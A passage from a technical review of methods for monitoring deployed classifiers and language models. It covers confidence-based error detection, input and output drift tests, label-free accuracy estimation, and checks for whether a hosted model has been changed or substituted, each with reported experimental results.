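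Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, also used information other than the classifier's confidence. Their system, TRUST-LAPSE, works with embeddings and computes two scores.

The latent-space mistrust score concerns a single input. The system compares the input's embedding with those of a random sample of the training data, in two ways. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding lies from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how widely that class is spread:

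d(h) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the new embedding, μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ_c is the covariance matrix that describes the spread of the class. The other measure, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two embeddings. TRUST-LAPSE multiplies a score based on distance by one based on similarity, so the result is high only when both scores indicate that an input is foreign.

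The sequential mistrust score assesses each input together with its neighbours. It uses a rank test to check whether a run of 25 latent-space scores for images, or 50 for sound and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), could come from the same distribution as the scores of training examples.

The latent-space score did better than MSP in all three media.

| Task | Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of TRUST-LAPSE |
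|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in images | CIFAR-10 | photographs of house numbers | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Recognising spoken digits | recordings of "zero" to "nine" | other spoken words | 62.6% | 73.9% |
| Detecting seizures in EEG | Stanford patients aged 20 to 60 | recordings from other institutions | 35.8% | 77.1% |

The advantage on images is uncertain because MSP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over five runs. The advantage on speech and EEG is much larger than the variation between runs.

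The EEG result for MSP is far below 50%, so the seizure detector tended to be more confident about recordings from other institutions than about those from Stanford. Two other scores based on the class probabilities were also below 40%. An operator who had seen MSP work on photographs and then used it on EEG would have had a monitor that tended to flag Stanford recordings over those from elsewhere. Flagging high confidence instead would have helped here, but nobody could know that without testing on recordings from other institutions.

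Bhaskhar and colleagues also examined what MSP responds to in speech, using spoken digits from a different source that the classifier had not trained on but still handled well. MSP had an AUROC of 62.1% when these digits counted as normal, so that only new words should raise an alarm, and 81.8% when they counted as foreign. MSP thus reacted more to a new source of recordings than to new words. With the same change, TRUST-LAPSE's AUROC fell from 73.9% to 50.6%. The MSP result qualifies the lesson from the two speech recognisers, because it shows that a classifier can lose confidence on inputs that it still gets right.

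TRUST-LAPSE needs more than strict black-box access, because its embeddings come from an encoder, which is the watched classifier without its final stage. A customer could get them only if the provider returned them with each answer. The customer would also need some of the training data, although 2% of it was enough. The customer could instead use a separate encoder and their own archive, as in the British X-ray trial, but the encoder's quality matters a great deal. When Bhaskhar and colleagues replaced their speech encoder with a weaker one (75% accurate on the digits instead of 85%), TRUST-LAPSE could no longer pick out the other words.

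The weaker encoder did reveal another use for the score, which is to warn, without any labels, that a classifier will perform poorly on new data. Trained on the smaller collection of digits, it was 97% accurate on that collection but only 42% accurate on the larger one, and TRUST-LAPSE correctly flagged the larger collection's recordings.

To test the sequential score, the team simulated 1,000 streams of 10,000 inputs in each medium, switching at random between familiar and foreign sources. The score misclassified fewer than 20% of inputs in over 93% of the EEG streams and over 97% of the speech streams, and detection accuracy on images was near 99% in over 95% of streams. The team did not count a late detection as an error if the delay was no longer than the window. The test also favours a method that pools neighbouring inputs, because each source stayed in place for at least 50 inputs at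 a time, and it does not show how well the score detects a single foreign input.

### Current text classifiers

In current models, low confidence still predicts errors better than chance in most tests, and how well it does so still varies a good deal between datasets of the same medium. The way users obtain the confidence has changed, because people increasingly use large language models to classify text. The user lists the permitted labels in a prompt and the model writes one of them, so the service has no softmax over the labels to report. A user with grey-box access can calculate a substitute from the token probabilities. With black-box access, the user can ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

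Access to token probabilities can make errors easier to detect. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested 11 open-weight models on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. Scores from token probabilities detected the models' errors with an average AUROC of 74% to 77%, depending on the formula, while black-box methods reached only 57% to 66%. MSP did better than both on text in 2016, with 82% to 96%, but the comparison is unfair to the language models because they had only a prompt, while the 2016 classifiers had trained on labelled examples of the same task.

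The one advantage of stated confidence in this test was calibration. With a five-step verbal scale, its average confidence came closer to the actual accuracy than that of any other method. This is of little use for monitoring single inputs, because a model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, yet its statements don't show which answers are wrong.

The ranking of the methods doesn't hold everywhere. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on four datasets. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 66%, against 62% for token probabilities and 57% for repeating the question four times. There are several possible reasons for the disagreement with Cook and Song. The two tests shared only one dataset, Cook and Song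 averaged over 11 models instead of one, and they scored complete labels where Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probability of the label token. An operator would have to compare the methods on the task at hand.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that models use very few different numbers when they state their confidence, which leaves the operator few thresholds to choose from. On a set of sentences from film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Sending the least confident 23.6% of answers to a human left the rest 97.9% accurate, but getting above 98% required moving to the next threshold and sending 39.7%. Using the probabilities of the digits in the stated number mostly solved this problem, but that again requires grey-box access, which the team notes several widely used services don't offer.

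Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI, avoids the difficulty by returning a probability for every label. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) measured how well these probabilities reveal Jev's mistakes when it judges other systems' answers. The AUROC was 84% on one set where Jev had to accept or reject an answer, and 74% on another. It was 68% where Jev chose the better of two answers from a collection called MENLO, 60% where it graded answers from the same collection, and 55% on another grading task. The model and the signal were the same throughout, so most of the difference between useful and nearly useless monitoring came from the kind of judgement and the data. One plausible cause of the drop from choosing to grading within MENLO is that neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart, so a grader can be unsure when it is right and only slightly less sure when it is wrong.

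*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports more favourable results, with output probabilities separating right from wrong answers well and consistently across four classification datasets, including news topics and yes-or-no questions.

A monitor can also learn to recognise errors from the text alone. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested separate models that read only a language model's input and output and estimate whether the answer is right. They reached an AUROC of 80%, the same as the token probabilities. A detector with access to the language model's internal activity did better than either. The text-only monitors had trained on examples from the same two datasets used to test them, so the 80% is not evidence that such a monitor would work on a new task before an operator has trained it on labelled answers from that task.

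### Current audio models

Audio-language models take a recording and a written question about it. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested four of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. The models had to write the letter of their choice first, so the probability of the most likely first token is very close to an MSP. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 74%, about the same as the best token-probability methods in Cook and Song's test. This suggests that audio as such is no harder for this signal than text. Individual results again varied much more, from 51% to 86%. The average over the four models was 83% on the easiest set and 66% on the hardest, which includes questions that can't be answered from the recording.

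A user who receives only the chosen letter can repeat the question and measure how much the answers disagree. Grace and Wang got an AUROC of 71% with ten repetitions, only three points less than with the probabilities. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, used the same method on three models and six sets of questions and got between 65% and 85%. Strict black-box access thus reduces accuracy less here than in the tests on text classifiers, but the user must make ten extra queries for every answer.

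Kuan and colleagues concluded that token probabilities are a poor signal for audio models, while Grace and Wang ranked them first. Grace and Wang used the probability of one letter, whereas Kuan and colleagues averaged over whole sampled answers, so their scores depended on the wording of the answer as well as the choice. Such small differences can determine which method appears to generalise.

Asking a model to check its own answer was the least dependable method. Kuan and colleagues asked the model Audio Flamingo 3 whether the recording supported the answer it had just given. The probability it gave to "true" had an AUROC of 89% on the set that includes unanswerable questions. On questions designed to catch the model inventing sounds, the AUROC was 44%, which is worse than chance and means the model tended to give wrong answers a higher probability than right ones. On ordinary questions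 it was between 61% and 72%, so a test on those alone would not have predicted either extreme.

Grace and Wang also removed the recordings, the models' main source of evidence, and left only the question and the choices. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points, but the models' average uncertainty rose only from 0.058 to 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first-token probability also became worse at revealing errors, with its AUROC falling by 11 points. A monitor that reads only confidence would therefore be weakest when the input had failed. One that also reads the inputs could check whether the recording contains any sound.

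### Unfamiliar inputs in recent tests

The questions about audio mostly test whether confidence reveals errors, but Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested MSP on unfamiliar sounds. They trained a network to identify seven kinds of machine by their noise, with 97.6% accuracy, and then gave it recordings of eight other kinds. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the recordings of known machines, MSP also accepted 36% of the recordings of unknown ones. Their own method, which uses embeddings from inside the network, accepted 22%. MSP thus still works on audio, but only as a rough filter.

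Hofmann and colleagues also studied networks that write text. One signal was perplexity, which is high when a network gives low probabilities to the words it writes. For a network trained to summarise BBC news, perplexity picked out posts from the discussion site Reddit with an AUROC of 83%, but for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail the AUROC was 42%, worse than guessing. In English-to-French translation, the AUROC was 91% for texts about computing and 45% for legal texts. Earlier researchers had seen summarisers respond to CNN articles with a stock sentence about image copyright. A network can give high probabilities to the words of a stock sentence, which may partly explain why perplexity failed on such articles.

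A related signal, the entropy of the network's word probabilities, did better than perplexity on average in summarisation and worse in translation. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an article has many good summaries, so a summariser is uncertain about its wording even on familiar material, while a translator has much less choice. How useful an output signal is therefore depends partly on how many right answers the task allows, which an operator can judge before testing.

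For images, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that the common benchmarks overstate how well MSP and competing methods work, because their training photographs are so varied. According to the paper, the methods do worse when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans, satellite pictures or photographs of factory parts. Many classifiers that organisations buy for a specific purpose are trained on this kind of narrow data.

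Text classifiers based on language models can also remain fairly confident about inputs that belong to none of their classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested such classifiers on realistic complaints from outside their list of diagnoses, such as migraine, rather than on nonsense text, which is trivial to flag. On a task with six classes, a classifier with no preference would have an entropy of 2.58 bits. Probabilities calculated from tokens had an entropy of 1.0 to 2.1 bits, equivalent to an even choice among two to four diagnoses. The paper's own method reached about 2.5 bits. A monitor also needs lower entropy on ordinary patients, since a classifier that was equally unsure about everything would also score 2.58 bits on the outside complaints but would flag every ordinary patient too.

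## Experiments on noticing drift and estimating accuracy without labels

A monitor has to pool many inputs to judge whether a service as a whole has got worse, because a warning about one doubtful input isn't enough to show that. Without labels, it can check whether the inputs or outputs have changed, how confident the model is, or how often other models disagree with it. Most of the experiments used images, but a few used text, speech or medical records.

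### Comparing outputs over time

A monitor can keep a record of a classifier's past outputs and test whether the recent ones still look the same. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of doing this. The best one builds on black-box shift estimation, but it asks only whether something has changed, not what the new class shares are. For each class, it compares the probabilities that the classifier gave that class on old and new images, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

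Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of images for which the probability of the class is at most z. Ten classes need ten tests, and each test could raise a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less, the monitor raises an alarm only if at least one test shows a gap so large that chance alone would produce it less than 0.5% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, then changed the new images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them, or removing some images of one class. The table shows the share of these changes that each kind of monitor detected.

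| What the monitor compares | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of all classes | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The labels only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| The raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Old and new images, through a second classifier trained to tell them apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Detection therefore depends heavily on how much information the service returns. With 100 images, a customer who receives only labels would detect less than half as many shifts as one who receives every class probability, and would do better comparing pixels instead. Rabanser and colleagues did not test services that return one confidence score with each label, as many do.

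Detection rates differed widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. When every new image belonged to the same class and some were also rotated or shifted, the monitor raised an alarm every time with only 20 images. It detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. When one class became rarer and nothing else changed, it raised an alarm 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Lipton and colleagues designed the original method for this kind of change, called label shift. The rates may be low partly because the mildest version removed only a tenth of the images of one of the ten classes, which lowers that class's share from 10% to 9.1%.

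### Comparing features from a separate model

A customer who gets only labels can watch the inputs instead. Piano, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models*, assumed that the customer knows little about the watched model and may not have its training data. A separate, ready-made network turns each image into an embedding. The monitor then compares the embeddings from the current period with those from a reference period by means of the Hellinger distance:

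H = √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i))

Here p_i is the share of reference values in interval i, and q_i is the share of current values in it. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the values used to be split evenly between two intervals and are now split 80 to 20, the distance is about 0.23.

The three tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, reading handwritten digits, and marking the logo, header, table and footer on synthetic invoices. All three take images as input, although the paper presents them as classification, handwriting recognition and document segmentation. The team mixed a growing share of altered images into batches of 1,000 and measured how well the distance separated altered batches from normal ones. With 10% of the images altered, the AUROC was as follows.

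| Alteration | The watched model's own features | A separate image classifier | A separate autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs subtly changed to fool the classifier | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Coloured instead of grey digits | 100% | 59% | 99% |
| Invoices with a coloured background | 98% | 82% | 88% |
| Invoices with a picture in the background | 50% | 75% | 50% |

(An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. This one had trained on a very large collection of images from the web.)

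With 20% of the images altered, both separate models reached at least 82% on every row, so outsiders can detect fairly large changes in images without access to the monitored model. For small changes, the choice of separate model matters. The image classifier used for the digits was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and it barely detected the change when a tenth of the digits were coloured.

In earlier work, the team had found that background pictures on invoices hardly affected the watched model's performance. The model's own features also changed little, with an AUROC of only 54% when 20% of the invoices had pictures. The separate classifier's AUROC was 98% at that level, so an operator who relied on it would have had frequent alarms about a change that did almost no harm.

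### Why a drift alarm is not evidence of lower accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless drift as well. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from one side and tested it on the same objects seen from the other side. The monitor detected the difference, but the classifier was about as accurate as before. The monitor also raised an alarm on the standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test images, which researchers normally treat as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this made no important difference to the classifier.

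Such alarms become more common as traffic grows, because a statistical test is designed to detect a difference of any size. In the ten-class test above, two batches of 100 images must differ by about 24 percentage points somewhere in their cumulative distributions to set off an alarm. For two batches of 10,000, a gap of 2.4 points is enough. A busy service will therefore produce alarms about changes too small to matter, unless the operator also sets a minimum size for the change.

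Accuracy can also fall without any drift in the inputs or outputs, as when radiologists revise what counts as a bleed. A monitor may also miss the change that lowers accuracy, as happened in an experiment on speech. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for programs that distinguish genuine recordings from synthetic speech. The monitor takes the detector's internal embedding of each recording and calculates its Mahalanobis distance to two groups of training examples, one genuine and one fake. A recording counts as close to a group if its distance is within the range of 95% of that group's members. If it is close to exactly one group, the system accepts the detector's answer. If it is close to both or neither, the monitor raises an alert and sends the recording to a human.

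The monitor needs the embeddings and the training data, so only the provider, or a customer with grey-box access and the training recordings, can use it. The team tested it on four detectors. Two had been trained on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark, and the table shows their error rates on that benchmark and two others. Each error rate is measured at the threshold where the detector mistakes fakes for genuine speech as often as it mistakes genuine speech for fakes.

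| Recordings | AASIST detector: error rate | AASIST detector: alerts | MHFA detector: error rate | MHFA detector: alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.1% | 18% | 1.4% | 21% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.9% | 23% | 17.5% | 20% |
| In-the-Wild | 7.0% | 76% | 7.3% | 58% |

Prokeš and colleagues conclude that the monitor correctly alerts operators to a mismatch between datasets. It did so on In-the-Wild, but on ASVspoof 5 the MHFA detector's error rate rose more than twelvefold while the share of alerts fell slightly. An operator who judged accuracy by the share of alerts would have seen no problem on ASVspoof 5 and would have thought the detector did much worse on In-the-Wild. Conversely, the two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 had error rates of only about 4% on new recordings from that benchmark, but the monitor raised alerts on 78% and 81% of those recordings, partly because the genuine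 speech also differed from the training examples.

The monitor was better at its other task, stopping the system from accepting fakes. One detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 62% of the fakes in In-the-Wild as genuine. When alerts went to a human, only 0.02% of the fakes got through without review, but the human had to check 80% of all recordings. A forensic laboratory might accept that workload, but a telephone bank probably could not.

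A 2025 proposal for clinical AI is to treat a change in the data and a fall in performance as two separate hypotheses, each with its own statistical test and its own limit on false alarms. For a hospital that can tolerate an accuracy of 80%, the null hypotheses might be

data: p(x) = q(x)

performance: accuracy in current use ≥ 80%

Unlabelled scans are enough to test whether the scans have changed, but testing whether accuracy has fallen requires labels, or an assumption that takes their place. Suppose radiologists check 100 random cases and the hospital raises an alarm if the program got 72 or fewer right. If the true accuracy is 80%, the alarm goes off less than 4% of the time. If it is 64%, the alarm goes off about 96% of the time, whether or not the scans look different. The test would detect a smaller fall, to 75%, only about 28% of the time.

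### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, replaces the labels with an assumption about confidence scores. It has three steps.

1. Run the classifier on labelled examples from the old data and calculate its error rate.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of old examples with a lower confidence score equals that error rate.
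3. Apply the same threshold to the new, unlabelled examples. The share below it is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a classifier gives ten old examples confidence scores of 99, 98, 96, 94, 91, 88, 83, 77, 64 and 52%, and gets two of them wrong. The threshold is set at 70% because two of the ten scores fall below it, matching the 20% error rate. Ten new examples score 97, 95, 92, 86, 81, 74, 69, 63, 58 and 51%. Four are below 70%, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. A simpler method uses the average confidence on the new examples, 77%, as the estimate.

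ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even when its threshold misclassifies some answers. If the two wrong answers among the old examples were those at 88% and 52%, ATC would count the one at 88% as right and the correct answer at 64% as wrong, and the two mistakes would cancel out. The estimate stays accurate as long as wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it remain equally common. If wrong answers above the threshold become more common than right answers below it, the estimate will be too high.

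Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in one simplified case, in which a classifier relies on one feature that always indicates the right class and another that is only correlated with it. Only the strength of that correlation changes in the new data. If the reliable feature also becomes less pronounced, ATC overestimates accuracy.

A customer who has some labelled examples from before the change can use ATC on a black-box service that returns a confidence score. In the 2022 experiments, the team used image networks and a small language model, DistilBERT, trained on labelled examples of each task. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. For both methods, the team first adjusted the confidence scores to match accuracy on the old data. A customer can do the same if the service returns the probabilities of all classes.

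| Task | New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | newly collected photographs, and sketches | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Classifying satellite images | later years and separate regions | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Classifying cells under a microscope | mostly other batches of experiments | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Predicting the star rating of Amazon reviews | other reviewers | 2.4 | 1.6 |
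| Detecting toxic comments | comments that do or don't mention particular social groups | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Recognising broad groups of animals | new kinds of animal within each group | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Recognising broad groups of objects | new kinds of object within each group | 29.9 | 20.1 |

ATC was the better method in every row, for both images and text, but its accuracy did not carry over from one to the other. The Amazon result is weak evidence because plain average confidence was also within 2.4 points, which suggests that the change of reviewers was an easy test. On toxic comments, a typical error of 7 points would make it hard to notice a 5-point fall in accuracy.

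The last two rows show the most serious weakness, which is larger errors on new kinds of input. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise dogs from some breeds and then have to recognise others. ATC's errors were 4 and 10 points on familiar kinds of animal and object, but 14 and 20 on new kinds. A version that uses all class probabilities instead of only the highest reduced the errors on new kinds to 11 and 18 points. New kinds of input are common in practice, and an operator without labels may not know they have arrived.

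### Learning to predict accuracy

Another way to estimate accuracy from outputs is to damage the inputs on purpose and observe how the outputs change. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, Redyuk, Rukat and colleagues designed such a method for software engineers and analysts who are not experts in machine learning. The user names possible errors, such as missing values or implausibly large numbers. A program then introduces these errors into labelled test data in varying amounts and runs the classifier on the damaged data. For each damaged set, it records the classifier's accuracy and a summary of its outputs, such as their percentiles. A regression model trained on these pairs then predicts accuracy from the summary alone. In use, the monitor needs only the classifier's outputs and raises an alarm when the predicted accuracy is too low.

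The preparation requires labelled data and many queries to the service, but no access to the model's internals. Redyuk and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression and a neural network, with three datasets and four kinds of damage. The method's predictions had an average error of about one percentage point in most cases, and it could tell slight declines from severe failures.

These errors are smaller than ATC's, but the comparison favours the learned predictor because it was trained on the kinds of damage it was later tested on. Redyuk and colleagues left combinations of errors and unfamiliar kinds of shift for later work. An experiment by Garg and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar shifts would be much harder to handle. They used labelled examples of familiar kinds of animal to correct a method that estimates the fall in accuracy from the fall in average confidence. On new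 kinds of animal, the correction reduced the method's error from 24 points to 13, while ATC had an error of 10 points without correction. A learned predictor is therefore best suited to faults that an operator can list in advance, such as a broken sensor or an empty field in a form.

### Buying a few labels

An operator can also use a drift signal to decide when labels are worth paying for. *MLDemon* (2021) combines unlabelled inputs with a small number of expert labels to continuously estimate accuracy, and chooses when to request more labels within a fixed budget. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), a survey, reports that the method was tested on eight realistic data streams.

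Suppose a hospital can afford 1,200 labels a year and its program is 82% accurate. If it buys 100 labels each month, the measured accuracy will usually be within 8 points of the true one. If it instead buys 25 in each of eleven quiet months, it can buy 925 in the month when the drift monitor raises an alarm, and the estimate for that month will usually be within 2.5 points. But the margin in the quiet months grows to 15 points, so the hospital could easily miss a decline that the monitor doesn't detect, and this risk increases as it saves more labels for alarms.

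Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to check whether drift is harmful using few labels. A second classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones, and an expert labels only the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the monitored model does well on these, the drift is probably harmless. This check needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labeling the full sample. However, the selected inputs are the least typical, so poor results on them can exaggerate the damage. The operator would need to label a random sample to find out how far overall accuracy has fallen.

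### Disagreement between models

Models that have learned the same task tend to agree on inputs where the training data determine the answer and disagree where they don't, so the rate of disagreement can serve as an estimate of the error rate. The simplest method is to train two copies of a classifier on the same data with different random starting points, then count how often they disagree.

Garg and colleagues included this version in their comparison. On photographs it did about as well as average confidence or better, and on satellite images its typical error was 5.7 points, compared with 12.8 for average confidence. But on Amazon reviews its error was 17.9 points, compared with 2.4 for average confidence, and it also did worse on toxic comments. A developer who chose between these methods using photographs could have picked the wrong one for text. One possible reason for the worse results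 on text is that two copies can make the same mistake, and the error then can't be detected from their agreement.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm only when a shift lowers accuracy. It needs a classifier whose final layer produces a range of plausible logits for each class instead of a single value. From these ranges, the monitor draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers to a batch of inputs and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's ordinary answers. It does the same for 1,000 batches of familiar data, and raises an alarm if a new batch's disagreement rate exceeds that of 90% of the familiar batches.

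The team tested D3M on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall. In the heart-disease dataset, classifiers trained on records of patients from Cleveland and Hungary and then received records from Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, but many classifiers do slightly worse on it. In Camelyon17, classifiers must find cancer in tissue slides from a new hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm on batches of 50 inputs.

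| Method | Heart-disease records | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing class probabilities, as in *Failing Loudly* | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Training a classifier to tell new inputs from old | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The two disagreement methods were the most consistent across the datasets. The classifier meant to detect new inputs was nearly perfect on patient records but useless on CIFAR-10.1, where the new photographs closely resemble the old ones. Class probabilities, the best signal in the 2018 experiments, also failed on CIFAR-10.1. With ten inputs, D3M caught 38% of the failing batches from the heart records, 40% from CIFAR-10.1 and 89% from Camelyon17. With 200 inputs, it caught at least 99% on all three.

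D3M's results depend on some favourable choices. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which fewer than 10% of normal batches set off an alarm, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs for each setting. An operator can make the same check on familiar data before deployment. But the team also chose D3M's settings partly for how well they detected the decline, which an operator can't do before a decline occurs. Results on heart records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. A false-alarm rate just under 10% would mean almost three false alarms a month for a hospital that checks one batch a day.

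The team used hospital data to test whether D3M ignores harmless drift. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to each half-year up to 2021. The patients changed over this time, but the model's performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, while several monitors that measure only distance between datasets raised them frequently. In another test, a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance dropped clearly, and D3M detected this about as well as the best competing methods. This shift was extreme, since 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older one.

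D3M can also miss real declines. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it detects a real decline hardly more often than it raises a false alarm if the alternatives can disagree with the classifier as much on familiar data as on new data. This is more likely when the classifier was poor to begin with.

A customer can't add D3M to a service they have bought, because D3M needs the special final layer and the features that feed into it. On the project's website, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using it for text classifiers built on a language model such as BERT, but they have tested it only on images and tables of patient data. They say it doesn't work for language models that classify text by following a prompt.

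The Stanford monitor for brain-bleed detection needs only the scans and the commercial program's labels. Its five models have different architectures, while D3M's alternatives share one set of features and can all miss whatever those features leave out. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, report that the monitor improved as they went from one model to five, with four or five working best. More training scans also helped, but the gains began to level off after about a quarter of the full set. This helps smaller hospitals, which may be unable to label many scans.

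All five models shared some errors with the commercial program, so using different architectures doesn't make their mistakes independent. The monitor's performance also differed by patients' sex, age and race, and Fang and colleagues think uneven training data are a likely cause. They expect the approach to work for other clinical tasks, but have tested it only on brain bleeds, and only as a warning about individual scans. A hospital could also track the monthly disagreement rate as a sign of falling accuracy, but it should first compare that rate with a sample of radiologists' labels, because disagreement estimated accuracy badly on text.

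## Detecting that a hosted model has changed, in the laboratory and on live services

A hospital that suspects its vendor has changed the program can resend a stored set of scans and compare the answers. But a slightly altered program gives the same answer to nearly every scan, so the set needs to contain inputs whose answers change even when the alteration is small.

### Image classifiers

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the highest probability. Altering the model's weights shifts its probabilities a little. If a classifier of handwritten digits gives an image a 95% chance of being a 3, a small shift doesn't change the label. If it gives 50% to a 3 and 49% to an 8, the same shift can change the label to an 8. A customer who sees only labels can therefore detect small changes in the probabilities by submitting inputs close to the boundary.

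Le Merrer and Trédan tested this idea in 2019. They compared ordinary test images with three kinds of specially chosen ones:

- images in which every pixel is randomly black or white
- ordinary images whose label changes when someone adds small random amounts to all the model's weights
- ordinary images altered just enough to push them over a boundary

A customer can make the random images without knowing anything about the model. Finding images that react to altered weights, or that lie just over a boundary, requires a copy of the original model, so these images suit a developer checking its own model on a remote device or server.

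The number of queries depends on how many of the chosen images change their label. If that share is p and the images react independently, s queries detect the alteration with probability

1 − (1 − p)^s

To detect it 99% of the time, the developer needs 7 images if half of them react, and 459 if only 1% do.

The team altered three digit classifiers by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation), setting small weights to zero, training further on new images, or embedding an owner's watermark. Fewer than 2% of the ordinary images got a different label after any of these alterations, and sometimes none in a set of 100 did. The labels of the special images changed far more often, but the best kind of image depended on the network. On one network, 86% of the images near a boundary got a different label after watermarking, while the images chosen by perturbing the weights did worst. On another,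 half of the images chosen by perturbing the weights got a different label after further training. The team also tested five larger image classifiers with photographs of faces, and the labels of images of this kind changed up to 15 times as often as those of randomly chosen ones.

The team did not detect very small alterations. When they set only the smallest weights of a digit classifier to zero, its accuracy on 10,000 test images stayed at 98.49%, and they found no image whose label had changed. Label-only monitoring cannot distinguish two models that give the same label to every input.

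A customer without the weights can still find inputs near a model's decision boundary. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) uses an autoencoder to compress ordinary images, varies the compressed versions slightly, and keeps the reconstructions that lie near the boundary. On digits, small photographs and faces, it detected every alteration tested with fewer than ten queries. The method needs a sample of the training data, which a trusted third party holds.

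In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) had nearly the opposite aim of recognising where a model came from even after someone had altered it. They used ordinary photographs and more than 1,000 image classifiers, made by modifying 35 originals. When the hidden model was one they already knew, they could often identify it in fewer than three queries by choosing photographs on which the known models disagreed. Recognising a model's family despite alterations is useful for tracing a copied model, but a match doesn't show that the model is unaltered.

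These three studies used only images. Classifiers for other kinds of data also have decision boundaries, but not every method of finding inputs near them works outside images. Some methods rely on very small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, which aren't possible with words.

### Comparing whole replies

The digit classifiers always gave the same image the same label, so one changed label proved that the model had changed. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it may answer the same prompt differently even when the model has not changed. A monitor therefore has to compare many replies.

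*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a provider serves one model in place of another, from change over time, where an endpoint changes although the provider considers the model the same. A monitor needs replies from a trusted copy of the model to check for substitution, but only the endpoint's own earlier replies to check for change over time.

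*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that works for both purposes and needs only the text of the replies.

1. Collect about ten replies to each of about 25 prompts from the trusted copy, or from the endpoint at an earlier date.
2. Collect the same number from the endpoint now.
3. Compare replies to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token or character.
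4. Calculate the distance between the two sources:

distance = average similarity within the old replies + average similarity within the new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new

5. Shuffle the replies between the two groups many times, and raise an alarm if the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones.

If replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average and replies from different sources match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the source makes no difference, the distance is about zero.

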